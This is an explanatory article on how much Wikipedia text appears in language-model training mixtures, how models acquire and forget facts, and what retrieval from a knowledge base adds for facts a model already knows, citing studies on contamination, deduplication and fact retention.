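# Wikipedia in pre-training data, and what a knowledge base adds for facts a language model already knows

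## What does it mean to say that a model already knows a fact?

A language model is a neural network that computes which words are likely to come next in a text or, in some older models, which words belong in a gap. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the network processes a very large body of text. After each prediction, a training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct words more probable. The pre-training corpus is the text used in this stage, a mixture of web pages, books, computer code and other sources that nearly always includes Wikipedia. Developers repeat some sources and use only part of others, and a source's mixture weight is its resulting share of the training text. A pass, or epoch, is one complete reading of a source. The training cutoff is the date after which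 no text entered the training data.

A knowledge base is a store of facts outside the model. It can hold documents, such as encyclopedia articles, or triples, which are facts written as subject, relation and object. Engineers connect models to knowledge bases to make answers more accurate, more current or easier to check. How much this helps depends on what the model could answer without the knowledge base.

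### From a training sentence to an answer

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) uses the triple (Dante, born-in, Florence) to define what it means for a language model to know a fact. Under this definition, the model knows the fact if it fills the blank in "Dante was born in ___" with "Florence". The model answers from its weights alone, without looking anything up. Facts it can produce this way are called its parametric knowledge, because weights are also called parameters.

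A fact enters a model's weights as a by-product of predicting text. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, use the example of Franklin D. Roosevelt. During pre-training, Google's T5 model had to restore missing words in a sentence about his birth. After further training on question answering, it had to answer a question about when he was born without consulting any text. They named this task closed-book question answering, after exams that students take without their textbooks. Closed-book accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly this way. For Dante, the training sentence might come from his Wikipedia article, and the closed-book question is "Where was Dante born?"

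A fact can be in the training text without being in the model's parametric knowledge. Google trained BERT, a 2018 model, on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. Petroni and colleagues tested its larger version on 2,937 birthplaces taken from Wikipedia, and its first choice was correct for 16.1% of them. On one-to-one relations, such as that between a country and its capital, its first choice was correct for 74.5%. Rare facts are the most likely to be missing from a model's parametric knowledge. Researchers use the term "long tail" for the many entities and facts that people seldom write about.

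The line between knowing and not knowing a fact is not sharp. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT ranked Rome first and Florence, the right answer, second, with practically the same probability. A test that accepts only the first choice counts this fact as unknown. Another wording of the blank might have reversed the order, which is why Petroni and colleagues regard their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows. Answer keys can also make a model seem to know less than it does. Roberts and colleagues reviewed by hand 150 T5 answers that an automatic check had marked wrong. Of these, 20 differed from the key only in phrasing, another 20 were correct but missing from the key, and 17 were for questions that nobody could answer without more context.

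Scores can also overstate what a model knows. BERT may have learned only that a name and a city often occur together, and nothing about birth. Guessing also raises scores on multiple-choice tests. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, wrote 910 four-option questions about events in the United States after their models' training cutoffs. Blind guessing would score 25%, but Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored 48.1% with no outside text. They suggest it did so partly by reasoning from older knowledge. Their definition of knowing a fact requires more than filling in one blank correctly. The model must answer questions about the fact accurately and consistently, and must separate true statements about it from false ones. By that standard, a single correct answer is weak evidence that a model knows a fact, and a single wrong answer doesn't prove that it doesn't.

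### Two ways of adding a fact

Retrieval augmentation leaves the weights as they are and changes what the model receives along with the question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the name. They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, and one network turned every passage into a list of numbers, a vector. When a question arrives, a second network turns it into a vector as well, and the system selects the handful of passages whose vectors match it best. A text-generating model then computes the probability of each answer given the question and each passage, and the system adds these up, weighting each passage by how well it matched:

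$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* the answer, *z* a passage and *k* the number of passages selected. If the best match for "Where was Dante born?" is the opening of his biography, the term *p*(Florence | question, passage) is high and Florence gets the highest probability. Ovadia and colleagues used a simpler version, which puts the selected passages in front of the question and has the model answer.

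A retrieval system still uses the model's parametric knowledge. In a test on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the system built by Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. A retrieval system's score therefore always reflects both the search and what the model already knew.

Knowledge injection puts the fact into the model itself. Developers can continue training on the knowledge base's documents or on sentences made from its triples, or attach extra trained modules that carry the new facts. The model then answers the Dante question closed-book, without being given a passage. Ovadia and colleagues also use the term for retrieval, but the narrower sense is more useful because the two methods fail differently. Retrieval can return the wrong page, while further training on the right page can still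 leave the model unable to use the fact.

Gold-context accuracy measures how well a model uses a fact when it certainly has it. Testers skip the search and give the model exactly the documents that contain the answer. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) tested BERT on the same fill-in-the-blank statements with no added text, with a retrieved paragraph, and with the Wikipedia snippet that accompanies each fact in the test.

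| Percent correct, BERT-large | No text | Retrieved paragraph | Matching Wikipedia snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplaces | 16.1 | 43.5 | 70.6 |
| One-to-one relations, such as capitals | 74.5 | 81.2 | 91.1 |

The snippets did not always state the answer, so the last column only approximates gold-context accuracy. Even so, BERT gained 27 points on birthplaces and 7 on one-to-one relations with the same search. Much of that difference came from what BERT could already recall without searching.

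### The question in the training text, or the answer

Developers have long worried that test material might slip into the training text, which can happen in two ways. In item contamination, the training text contains the test questions and answers themselves, for instance on a quiz page with "Where was Dante born?" and "Florence" printed below it. In source contamination, it contains documents that hold the answers, such as Dante's Wikipedia article, but not the questions.

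Nearly all published work on contamination concerns test items. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), a study of a large web corpus, separates input contamination, where only the question side of a test example appears in the corpus, from input-and-label contamination, where the answer appears too. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search tool for very large corpora, distinguishes three types: the question and answer exactly as in the test, the question with its answer in ordinary prose, and the question alone. All of these categories require the question to appear, so none covers a page that states the fact without posing the question.

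*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that an automatic comparison with the training data flagged more than 90% of the examples in three reading tests, QuAC, SQuAD 2 and DROP, as possibly contaminated. In every match checked by hand, the source passage was in the training data but the question-answer pair was not, so the paper concluded that the model gained only background information. That is a fair conclusion for a reading test, since the passage comes with the question anyway. But in a closed-book test, or a test of whether a knowledge base helps, the background information contains the answer.

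Current cleaning methods also remove test items without removing the facts they test. The developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, split each test item into a question, an answer and, where there is one, a passage. They then searched all their training data for overlapping word sequences, giving rare sequences more weight, and deleted every document that scored 0.85 or higher. The main sweep found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents. This is careful work, and it addresses the worry about test items in the training data. Applied to the Dante question, it would delete the quiz page but leave the biography, which shares only a name and a verb with the question, and every travel guide and school essay that mentions where Dante came from. To remove the fact, a developer would have to find and delete all the text that states or implies it, and doing this for every fact in a test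 would come close to deleting the encyclopedia.

No developer would want to prevent source contamination, because learning facts from documents is much of the point of pre-training. The contamination becomes a problem only when someone uses the model to measure something else, such as the value of a knowledge base built from the same documents.

### Why Wikipedia matters twice

Wikipedia is usually a small but dependable share of a language model's training text, and many question-answering tests come from it. For Natural Questions, annotators received a Google query with a Wikipedia page and marked the answer on the page. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains 113,000 question-answer pairs that require combining several Wikipedia articles. In *KILT*, Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020) tied eleven such datasets to a single copy of Wikipedia from August 2019, with 5.9 million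 articles. They made sure that this copy contained the evidence for each of the roughly 3.2 million examples. Outside one group of tasks, they dropped an average of 18% of the development and test examples because these matched the copy poorly.

Retrieval systems also mostly search Wikipedia passages. The 21 million passages used by Lewis and colleagues became a standard collection, and *GrepSeek* (Salemi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) still uses a Wikipedia corpus of that size to test a search agent, a model that issues its own searches, on benchmarks including Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Wikipedia is a practical choice because anyone can download it and a shared corpus makes results comparable. But this means that the question, the passage that answers it and part of what the model learned in pre-training all come from the same encyclopedia.

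On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 answered 71.2% correctly from its weights, with some worked examples in the prompt. The system of Lewis and colleagues, which could search all of Wikipedia, had scored 68.0%. On Natural Questions, GPT-3 scored 29.9%, against 44.5% for the retrieval system. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" suggests that this may be because those questions depend on very fine-grained details of Wikipedia. Whether a test that draws on Wikipedia covers facts a model already knows therefore depends on the facts and on the model, and larger models tend to know more of them.

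### What a test of known facts can measure

A knowledge base has little room to improve a model's answers about facts the model can already recall, so a test made of such facts gives little evidence about the knowledge base. The BERT figures contradict the stronger claim that retrieval is useless for anything in Wikipedia.

If a model already knows the answers, a useless search method can look adequate when only the answers are checked. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, checked 9,000 training questions for search agents against the standard 2018 Wikipedia collection. For 3,321 of them, the annotated evidence was missing from the collection, so no search could return it. An agent with an 8-billion-parameter model still answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once, and 831 of them on every attempt. Other passages may have helped occasionally,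 but the researchers attribute the successes largely to parametric memory.

The same effect can hide the difference between a good method and a poor one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, tested GPT-5 on 74 HotpotQA questions. It got half of them right without documents and 84% with the gold documents. Four retrieval systems scored between 84% and 87%. The researchers then replaced the people, places and things in the questions and documents with unfamiliar ones. Accuracy without documents fell to 1%, and the four systems scored between 30% and 47%, which widened the gap between best and worst from two questions to thirteen. The sample is small, so each question is worth more than a percentage point. The new questions were also harder in other ways, since accuracy with the gold documents fell to 43%.

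A useful method can also show no gain on a test if the model already answers nearly every question correctly. GPT-4 scored 95.1% on a college biology test without retrieval, a figure cited in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), an evaluation of a retrieval product by its own makers. A perfect knowledge base could add at most 4.9 points there, which the makers say is about the size of the model's ordinary variation from run to run. They have an interest in explaining away small gains, but the 4.9-point limit follows from the score itself. A result of "no improvement" on such a test may mean that the model knew the facts, that the method failed to deliver them, or that the test was not sensitive enough to detect a real gain, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

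Wikipedia text can still help models when they lack the facts it contains. *ListQA* (2026) tests questions whose answers are lists, which require many facts at once. Every model tested improved greatly when given the Wikipedia page behind each question, far more than when allowed to reason for longer. The page also changed how the models ranked. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, scored below GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite when all three answered from memory, but above both when they had the page.

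## How much of the training text is Wikipedia, and how often is it read?

Developers who describe their training mixtures usually report each source's share of the text. For a particular fact, the number of passes over the source matters more, because it determines how often the sentence that states the fact comes up in training. The research group EleutherAI published both numbers for every source in the Pile, an English corpus it released at the end of 2020.

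### The Pile, worked through

Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, describe a mixture of 22 sources, among them web pages, books, medical papers, court opinions, computer code and film subtitles. English Wikipedia takes up 6.38 GiB (a gibibyte is about 1.07 billion bytes), or 0.77% of the 825.18 GiB of raw text. The makers then repeated the sources they considered best. One full run through the Pile includes one pass over the web pages, two over the medical papers and three over Wikipedia, more than over any other source. Three passes make 19.13 GiB, and all the repetition together brings the corpus to 1,254.20 GiB:

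$$\frac{6.38 \times 3}{1254.20} \approx 1.53\%$$

Tripling the Wikipedia text only doubled its share of the corpus, because the makers also repeated most of the other sources and the whole corpus grew by half.

Gao and colleagues followed GPT-3 in repeating good sources. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). According to the GPT-3 paper, Wikipedia had 3 billion tokens and made up 3% of the training mixture, which is 9 billion tokens, or three passes. The web crawl had 410 billion tokens and made up 60% of the mixture, so training covered less than half of it. An average Wikipedia sentence therefore came up about seven times as often as an average sentence from the crawl.

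The Pile repeats text by including extra copies of it, so removing duplicates also removes the extra passes. Bloomberg, the financial data company, did this before using the Pile to train BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model from 2023. A model "trained on the Pile" has therefore not necessarily been trained on three passes through Wikipedia.

Bloomberg's count of what remained also casts doubt on the 6.38 GiB. It found 5.9 million Wikipedia documents averaging 2,988 characters, or about 17.6 billion characters. The Pile's figures imply almost the same number of documents, 6.0 million, but an average length of only 1.11 KiB, roughly 1,140 characters. For the Pile's web pages, Stack Exchange posts and Hacker News threads, the two sets of averages agree to within about 1%. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) lists a later copy of Wikipedia, together with its sister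 project Wikibooks, at 16.2 billion bytes in 6.2 million documents, which is also close to Bloomberg's total. The Pile's table therefore seems to understate the size of English Wikipedia by more than half. If so, either Wikipedia made up nearly 4% of the Pile with three passes, or it made up 1.53% with little more than one. The published figures are not enough to tell which.

### Mixtures published since

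Labelled Wikipedia text makes up between 0.04% and 8.6% of later developers' training text. C4, which Google made for its T5 model, has no labelled Wikipedia portion because it consists entirely of web pages. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 are model families from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data along with its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer family. The Common Pile is a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text used to train two small models called Comma (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025, *The Common Pile v0.1*).

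| Corpus or model | Labelled Wikipedia slice | Share of training text | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (2019 web crawl) | None | Not counted separately | Unknown |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | 3% | About 3 |
| The Pile (end of 2020) | English Wikipedia, 6.38 GiB | 1.53% | 3, as published |
| BloombergGPT (2023) | English Wikipedia of July 2022, 24 billion tokens | 3.35% | About 0.8 |
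| OLMo 2 (2024–2025) | Wikipedia and Wikibooks, 3.7 billion tokens | 0.09% | 1 to 1.6, depending on the model |
| Common Pile, Comma on 1 trillion tokens (2025) | Eight English Wikimedia sites, about 14 billion tokens | 8.6%, and 15.3% in the final phase | About 6 |
| Olmo 3 (late 2025) | Wikipedia and Wikibooks, 3.69 billion tokens | 0.04% | About 0.7 |

The Wikipedia slices differ too much for a direct comparison of their shares. Bloomberg added its own copy of Wikipedia because the copies in the Pile and C4, which it also used, were outdated. The new slice has six times as many tokens as the Wikipedia text left in Bloomberg's version of the Pile. It contains 22.2 million documents, but English Wikipedia had only about 6.5 million articles in 2022, so most of the documents cannot be ordinary articles. Bloomberg also noticed that the text split into unusually many tokens for its length,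 a sign of leftover markup. Readable encyclopedia prose therefore probably makes up far less than 3.35% of the mixture. Training stopped after 569 billion of the roughly 709 billion available tokens, or about 0.8 of a pass over the Wikipedia slice if Bloomberg drew evenly on all its sources.

In the Common Pile, "Wikimedia" covers Wikipedia, Wiktionary, Wikisource, Wikinews, Wikibooks, Wikiquote, Wikiversity and Wikivoyage, along with the talk pages where editors discuss changes. This slice has 57.4 GB of text after filtering. If English Wikipedia's articles come to about 17 GB, as the Bloomberg and OLMo 2 figures suggest, they make up about 30% of the slice, or between 2% and 3% of the whole mixture. This estimate doesn't affect the number of passes over the articles, because training repeated the slice as a unit.

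Wikimedia has a large share of the Common Pile partly because Kandpal and colleagues left out most web pages and recent books, which are under copyright. They also weighted sources by quality. For each source that was large enough, they trained a small model on that source alone, tested it, and raised or lowered the source's weight according to the result, up to a maximum of six passes per trillion tokens. Wikimedia received all six. The collection's patents, with more than eleven times as much text, received a quarter of a pass and had half of Wikimedia's share.

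### Why a falling share need not mean fewer passes

A source's mixture weight *w*, the total number of training tokens *T* and the size of the source *S* give the number of passes:

$$\text{passes} = \frac{w \times T}{S}$$

GPT-3's training included three passes over Wikipedia (3% of 300 billion tokens, divided by Wikipedia's 3 billion). Clean English Wikipedia has stayed at about 3 to 4 billion tokens in these mixtures, while the total has grown from 300 billion tokens to around 6 trillion. In a 6-trillion-token mixture, the same three passes would take a weight of only about 0.19%, a sixteenth of GPT-3's 3%.

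Wikipedia's share of OLMo 2's training text is about a thirtieth of its share in GPT-3's. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model still trained on every Wikipedia document once, because it made one pass over the complete mixture. The larger models trained on 5 and 6.06 trillion tokens, more than the 3.90 trillion in the mixture. If they repeated all the sources at the same rate, they made about 1.3 and 1.6 passes over Wikipedia.

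Exposure to labelled Wikipedia text did drop in Olmo 3, but by far less than its share of the training data suggests. Ettinger and colleagues trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in total, of which 2.51 billion came from a 3.69-billion-token pool of Wikipedia and Wikibooks text. Of the 6.67 million documents in that pool, 4.24 million contributed at least one token, so more than a third went unused at this stage of training.

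Olmo 3's mixture repeats some sources, with about three passes over educational computer code and four and a half over mathematical web pages. Wikipedia, the most repeated source in the Pile, was used at close to the average rate for the mixture, which was 64% of the tokens in the pool. Ettinger and colleagues chose most of the mixture weights by training many tiny models on different mixtures and predicting from their scores which mixture would do best. They also followed a principle that fits Wikipedia's case, that a small source, however valuable, can hardly affect a model over trillions of tokens and is better saved for a later stage.

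After the main run, many developers continue training for a short time on text they consider especially good, so a figure for the main run alone can leave out some readings of Wikipedia. Kandpal and colleagues call this stage the cool-down. During it they gradually reduced the size of the weight adjustments to zero and raised Wikimedia's share from 8.6% to 15.32%. The cool-down for the smaller training budget covers 37.7 billion tokens, so it adds only 0.4 of a pass over Wikimedia. The model trained on 2 trillion tokens repeated the whole recipe twice and so made about twelve passes. Walsh and colleagues likewise put all of OLMo 2's Wikipedia text into the pool for its final stage, which they call mid-training.

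### Copies without a label

The passes in the table count only the text that developers labelled as Wikipedia, but general web crawls also pick up Wikipedia's pages. Google built C4 from one crawl in April 2019 and had about 156 billion tokens left after filtering. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* ranks C4's websites by number of tokens, with Google's patent site first, the English Wikipedia second and its mobile version third. T5, the model that Roberts and colleagues tested on closed-book questions, was trained on C4, so its training text included a great deal of Wikipedia without anyone adding it separately.

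In QNLI, a test built from Wikipedia, a model decides whether a given sentence contains the answer to a given question. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* finds exact matches in C4 for 53.6% of the test's sentences but only 1.8% of its questions, which is source contamination with very little item contamination. It also finds exact matches for 4.6% and 5.7% of the statements in two parts of LAMA, the fill-in-the-blank test that Petroni and colleagues gave to BERT. A model trained on C4 could complete those statements by repeating a sentence from its training text. These percentages are all lower limits on contamination with the facts, because the search misses pages that word a sentence differently.

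Other websites republish Wikipedia's articles, which its licence allows if they give credit and keep the same licence. The Common Pile's web slice may be especially rich in these copies, because Kandpal and colleagues built it by searching 52 web crawls for Creative Commons notices, which proper copies of Wikipedia carry. They then checked the thousand largest sites by hand and kept 537. The web slice makes up 8.7% of the main run, slightly more than Wikimedia, and the model was also trained on it for six passes.

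#### What deduplication removes

Developers delete repeated documents before training, which takes care of many of these copies. For Olmo 3's web text, Ettinger and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. They deleted exact copies, which reduced the pool from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion.
2. They grouped documents that were almost identical, such as the same article with different headers on different sites, and kept the most recently crawled one from each group. This left 9.8 billion.
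3. They searched for passages of 500 bytes or more, roughly 80 English words, that occurred more than once, and removed the extra occurrences. This took out another 14% of the text.

The second step would remove a website that copies Dante's biography in full. The third step would probably remove three paragraphs of it pasted into a school project's page. A single copied sentence would remain, and so would every page that gives his birthplace in its own words. Deduplication compares wording, so it can limit how often a model trains on an article, but it has little effect on how often a widely repeated fact appears.

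The deduplication method also affects how many copies of an article remain. Kandpal and colleagues compared documents across all their sources and treated two as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-grams (overlapping runs of 20 words). A copy of an article with a fifth of new material added would usually not count as a duplicate. Bloomberg removed duplicates within the Pile, C4 and its new Wikipedia copy separately, so BloombergGPT's training text could contain three versions of the same article from different dates, each giving, for instance, a different population for the same town.

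Olmo 3 probably has a similar overlap. Ettinger and colleagues describe the three steps only for the web pool, and the labelled Wikipedia text comes from an older collection, so an article could enter the mixture once from each source. The labelled text dates from March 2023 and the crawls run to the end of 2024, so the crawled version could be almost two years newer.

A model can train on web copies of Wikipedia articles more often than on the labelled Wikipedia text. After removing duplicates, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately repeated some web pages. They used an automatic classifier to score every page for quality, then, within each topic, repeated the best pages up to seven times and dropped the worst. In one example they give, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. A Wikipedia article with a high score could therefore have appeared seven times through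 the web crawl and not at all through the Wikipedia slice, but how often this happened is unclear. The classifier's examples of high quality were mainly chatbot conversations and simple explanations of difficult subjects, so an encyclopedia article would not necessarily score well.

#### Questions made from Wikipedia

Olmo 3 gets its largest known amount of Wikipedia-derived text in midtraining, which covers 100 billion tokens after the main run. To make the Wiki-to-RCQA dataset, Ettinger and colleagues had another language model, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, write questions and answers about Wikipedia passages. Midtraining used 3.0 billion tokens of this dataset, in 16.3 million documents averaging about 180 tokens each. That is more text than the labelled Wikipedia slice contributed to the main run. It is also 3.0% of midtraining, about seventy times Wikipedia's share of the main run.

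This data was meant to improve reading comprehension. In a trial run, a model trained on a 10-billion-token mixture that included 4.2 billion tokens of it scored nearly two points higher on a group of question-answering tests than a model trained on web text alone. Most of the gain came on DROP, SQuAD and CoQA, which supply the passage along with the question, so the trial provides little evidence on whether Olmo 3 recalls more facts from Wikipedia without a passage. However, the data did present many Wikipedia facts to the model as questions with answers, which are much closer to a closed-book test than an article is.

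This weakens the usual assurance that a model has not trained on the test. Ettinger and colleagues used a new method to keep evaluation data out of the midtraining mixture. But among millions of generated questions about Wikipedia, some will ask for the same fact as a question in Natural Questions or HotpotQA, even if no test text leaked. Olmo 3's developers published the data, so outside researchers can at least look for these cases.

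The Common Pile's question data includes some published question sets, in a slice of openly licensed task data that made up 0.51% of the main run and was also read six times. The slice includes SQuAD, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and WikiHop, all of which draw on Wikipedia. A researcher who wants to test a Comma model on one of them must first check whether the training text contains the test questions or only the training questions. Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model without the slice to see whether it gave their models an unfair advantage, and the average score over seven tests fell only from 40.8 to 40.0. None of the seven was a closed-book test on Wikipedia facts, so the comparison doesn't rule out an advantage on such tests.

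### What commercial developers leave to inference

All the newer mixtures in the table come from developers who published a breakdown of their data. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish mixture weights for their current commercial models. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often keep their data private too. Ettinger and colleagues complain that prominent experiments on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, build on open-weight models whose pre-training and midtraining data outsiders cannot examine.

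It is safe to assume that a large language model's training text includes Wikipedia. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that most large models use the English edition, and names GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and Meta's LLaMA as examples. A developer who left out the separate Wikipedia dataset would still get many articles through web crawls, unless they blocked the site and its copies. It is much harder for outsiders to work out how many times a model was trained on Wikipedia, the date of the copy used, and how much question data was generated from it.

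*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates Wikipedia's share of the text used to build a model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A common type of tokenizer starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, so the order of its merges depends on how frequent each pair was. Many companies release this ordered list even when they keep their data private. The paper compares the order with pair frequencies in known kinds of text, such as web pages, code and Wikipedia, and estimates which blend would produce it. The estimated Wikipedia share is 3.7% for Anthropic's Claude, 3.0% for Google's Gemma, 0.2% for GPT-3.5 and 0.0% for GPT-4o.

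These estimates describe the text used to train the tokenizer, which can differ from the text used to train the model. The estimate for GPT-2's tokenizer is 0.0%, which is right, because OpenAI had removed Wikipedia from the web text it collected for GPT-2. But OpenAI reused that tokenizer for GPT-3, whose training text was 3% Wikipedia. The method can also miss small shares. The estimate for the tokenizer of EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX is also 0.0%, although EleutherAI trained it on the Pile, which is at least 1.53% Wikipedia by its makers' count. An estimate of zero for GPT-4o is therefore no reason to think that it trained without Wikipedia.

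## Which Wikipedia facts do models retain?

A model trained only on Wikipedia can still fail most questions about it. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained twelve models of up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia alone, for one to six passes. These models reached 7.4% on PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure Wikipedia subjects, but 66% on questions whose subject and answer often appear together in the text. Open models of similar size, trained on at least twenty times as much text, scored 8.7% to 14.9% overall. The best of them did better mostly because they missed fewer rare facts.

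Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, found the same pattern with an easier kind of test. They trained eight models of 172 to 432 million parameters on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For each fact, the test compares complete statements, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and the same sentence with other cities, and takes the one the model gives the highest probability as its answer. The models got 28% to 34% of the facts right. Accuracy was 79% to 89% for facts whose subject and object appeared together in at least 1,024 Wikipedia sentences, and 26% to 33% for the rest. The averages imply that about 3% of the tested facts were in the frequent group.

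Facts that appear often may also be easier to learn for other reasons, so these comparisons don't prove that repetition causes learning. To test that, researchers have to set how often each fact appears.

### How a fact builds up and fades

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, added invented facts to a real pre-training run. GPT-4 wrote 120 passages in the style of Wikipedia articles about things that do not exist, such as a government of Mars. The researchers then resumed the training of OLMo, the predecessor of OLMo 2, from copies saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Each training step processed about 4 million tokens and then adjusted the weights once. The passages followed three schedules, with 40 passages on each:

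- the same text ten times, 100 steps apart
- ten different wordings of the text, also 100 steps apart
- the text once, at the start

Ordinary training then continued for another 1,500 steps. Throughout, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the correct ending of each of 1,800 test sentences. Some sentences came word for word from the passages, some were paraphrases, and some required combining several statements.

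The probability of the correct ending jumped within a few steps of each mention, then fell until the next one. It didn't fall all the way back, so it rose overall as a fact was repeated. The jump was largest for sentences copied from the passage and smallest for those that combined statements. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each mention than the 1-billion-parameter model, but a model that had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens learned no faster than one that had trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues conclude that more training text helps mainly by repeating more facts often enough for the model to retain them, not by making the model learn better.

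The forgetting follows a regular curve. If *R* is the share of the gain that remains *t* steps after the last mention, then

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

For the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, *a* was 0.25 for sentences copied from a passage that had appeared ten times in the same wording, so each tenfold increase in the number of steps removed about a quarter of the original gain. When the passage had appeared in ten different wordings, *a* was 0.21. Identical copies produced larger jumps that faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two schedules had reached similar levels.

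Varied wording does more than exact repetition to help a model use a fact in a new context. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained on one repeated sentence did much worse than models trained on varied restatements when questions required applying the fact or combining it with others. A model that has trained many times on "Dante was born in Florence" may complete that sentence but still miss a question about his birthplace. Deduplication keeps rewordings, which are the more useful kind of repetition.

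The benefit of rewording also depends on model size. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) finds that it helps models with at least 7 billion parameters but slightly harms a 1-billion-parameter model. Chang and colleagues' smaller model, at about 500 billion training tokens, also forgot reworded passages slightly faster than identical ones.

### How far apart can the mentions be?

Chang and colleagues extended the forgetting curves to estimate how much further training would erase the whole gain from ten mentions of a fact. For the 7-billion-parameter model tested on paraphrased sentences, they estimated 72 to 295 billion tokens. With batches a sixteenth of the size, the estimate was 2.5 to 8 billion. From this they derive a "learnability threshold", a gap between mentions beyond which a fact never accumulates enough probability to become the model's answer.

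A fact that appears once in Wikipedia and nowhere else comes up only once or twice in a 6-trillion-token training run. To come up every 100 billion tokens, it would need about sixty mentions. This threshold is a rough guide, because the researchers observed forgetting for 1,500 steps, or about 6 billion tokens, and extrapolated at least tenfold. They also measured probabilities rather than answers, and they expect the threshold to differ from fact to fact.

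A larger experiment confirms that both the gap and the timing matter. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted biographies, book passages and test questions, choosing at random which texts appeared and how many times (1, 4, 16, 64 or 256). Because the choice was random, differences in recall come from the number of copies, not the difficulty of the text. For the same number of copies, models trained on the larger corpus recalled the texts less well. The final model did not recall texts inserted only during the first quarter of training. It recalled more when the texts were inserted only during the last quarter than when the same texts were spread over the whole run.

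This supports using Wikipedia text in the final stages of training, as the Comma and OLMo 2 developers did. Mentions at that point should have more effect than the same number of mentions early on, because the model has little training left in which to forget them.

Wei and colleagues also show that how much a model seems to remember depends on the prompt. After training on 16 copies of each biography in 100 billion tokens of data, the 8-billion-parameter model could supply a missing detail with almost 100% accuracy if the prompt repeated the rest of the text, but it did far worse when given only the person's name. With many copies, rewording the biographies improved recall from the name alone.

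### Is there a threshold for a whole source?

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) tested how much of the training text must come from a source before a model learns that source's facts. The researchers invented hundreds of thousands of people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Each time a biography appeared in training, its five sentences had a new order and wording. The researchers mixed these biographies with educational web pages and trained Pythia models, an open family designed for research, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then asked the models to complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

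| Biographies' share of the mixture | 70M-parameter model, 320,000 people | 410M-parameter model, 1.28 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Near zero | Near zero |
| 20% | Near zero | Near zero |
| 30% | About where accuracy starts to rise | Near zero |
| 40% | Rising | About 80% |

These results are for runs of 32 billion tokens. Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. At a 20% share, accuracy stayed near zero even after the researchers extended the smaller model's run sixteenfold and the larger model's fourfold. By then each biography had appeared about 3,200 times for the smaller model and 200 times for the larger. (The paper reverses these counts, but its dataset sizes imply this order.) A similar jump occurred when they held the share constant and increased model size, and again in models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

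Gu and colleagues explain the jump by limited capacity. Training reduces the prediction error on the whole mixture, and a small model reduces it most by using its capacity for patterns in the web text. Storing biographies lowers the error only once they come up often enough. From this they derive the minimum frequency *f* that a fact needs in the training text, where *M* is the size of the model and *α* describes how quickly the error on web text falls as models grow:

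$$f_{\text{min}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

The theory predicts an exponent of about 1.28, and the experiments gave 1.15. At the experimental value, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about fourteen times as rare.

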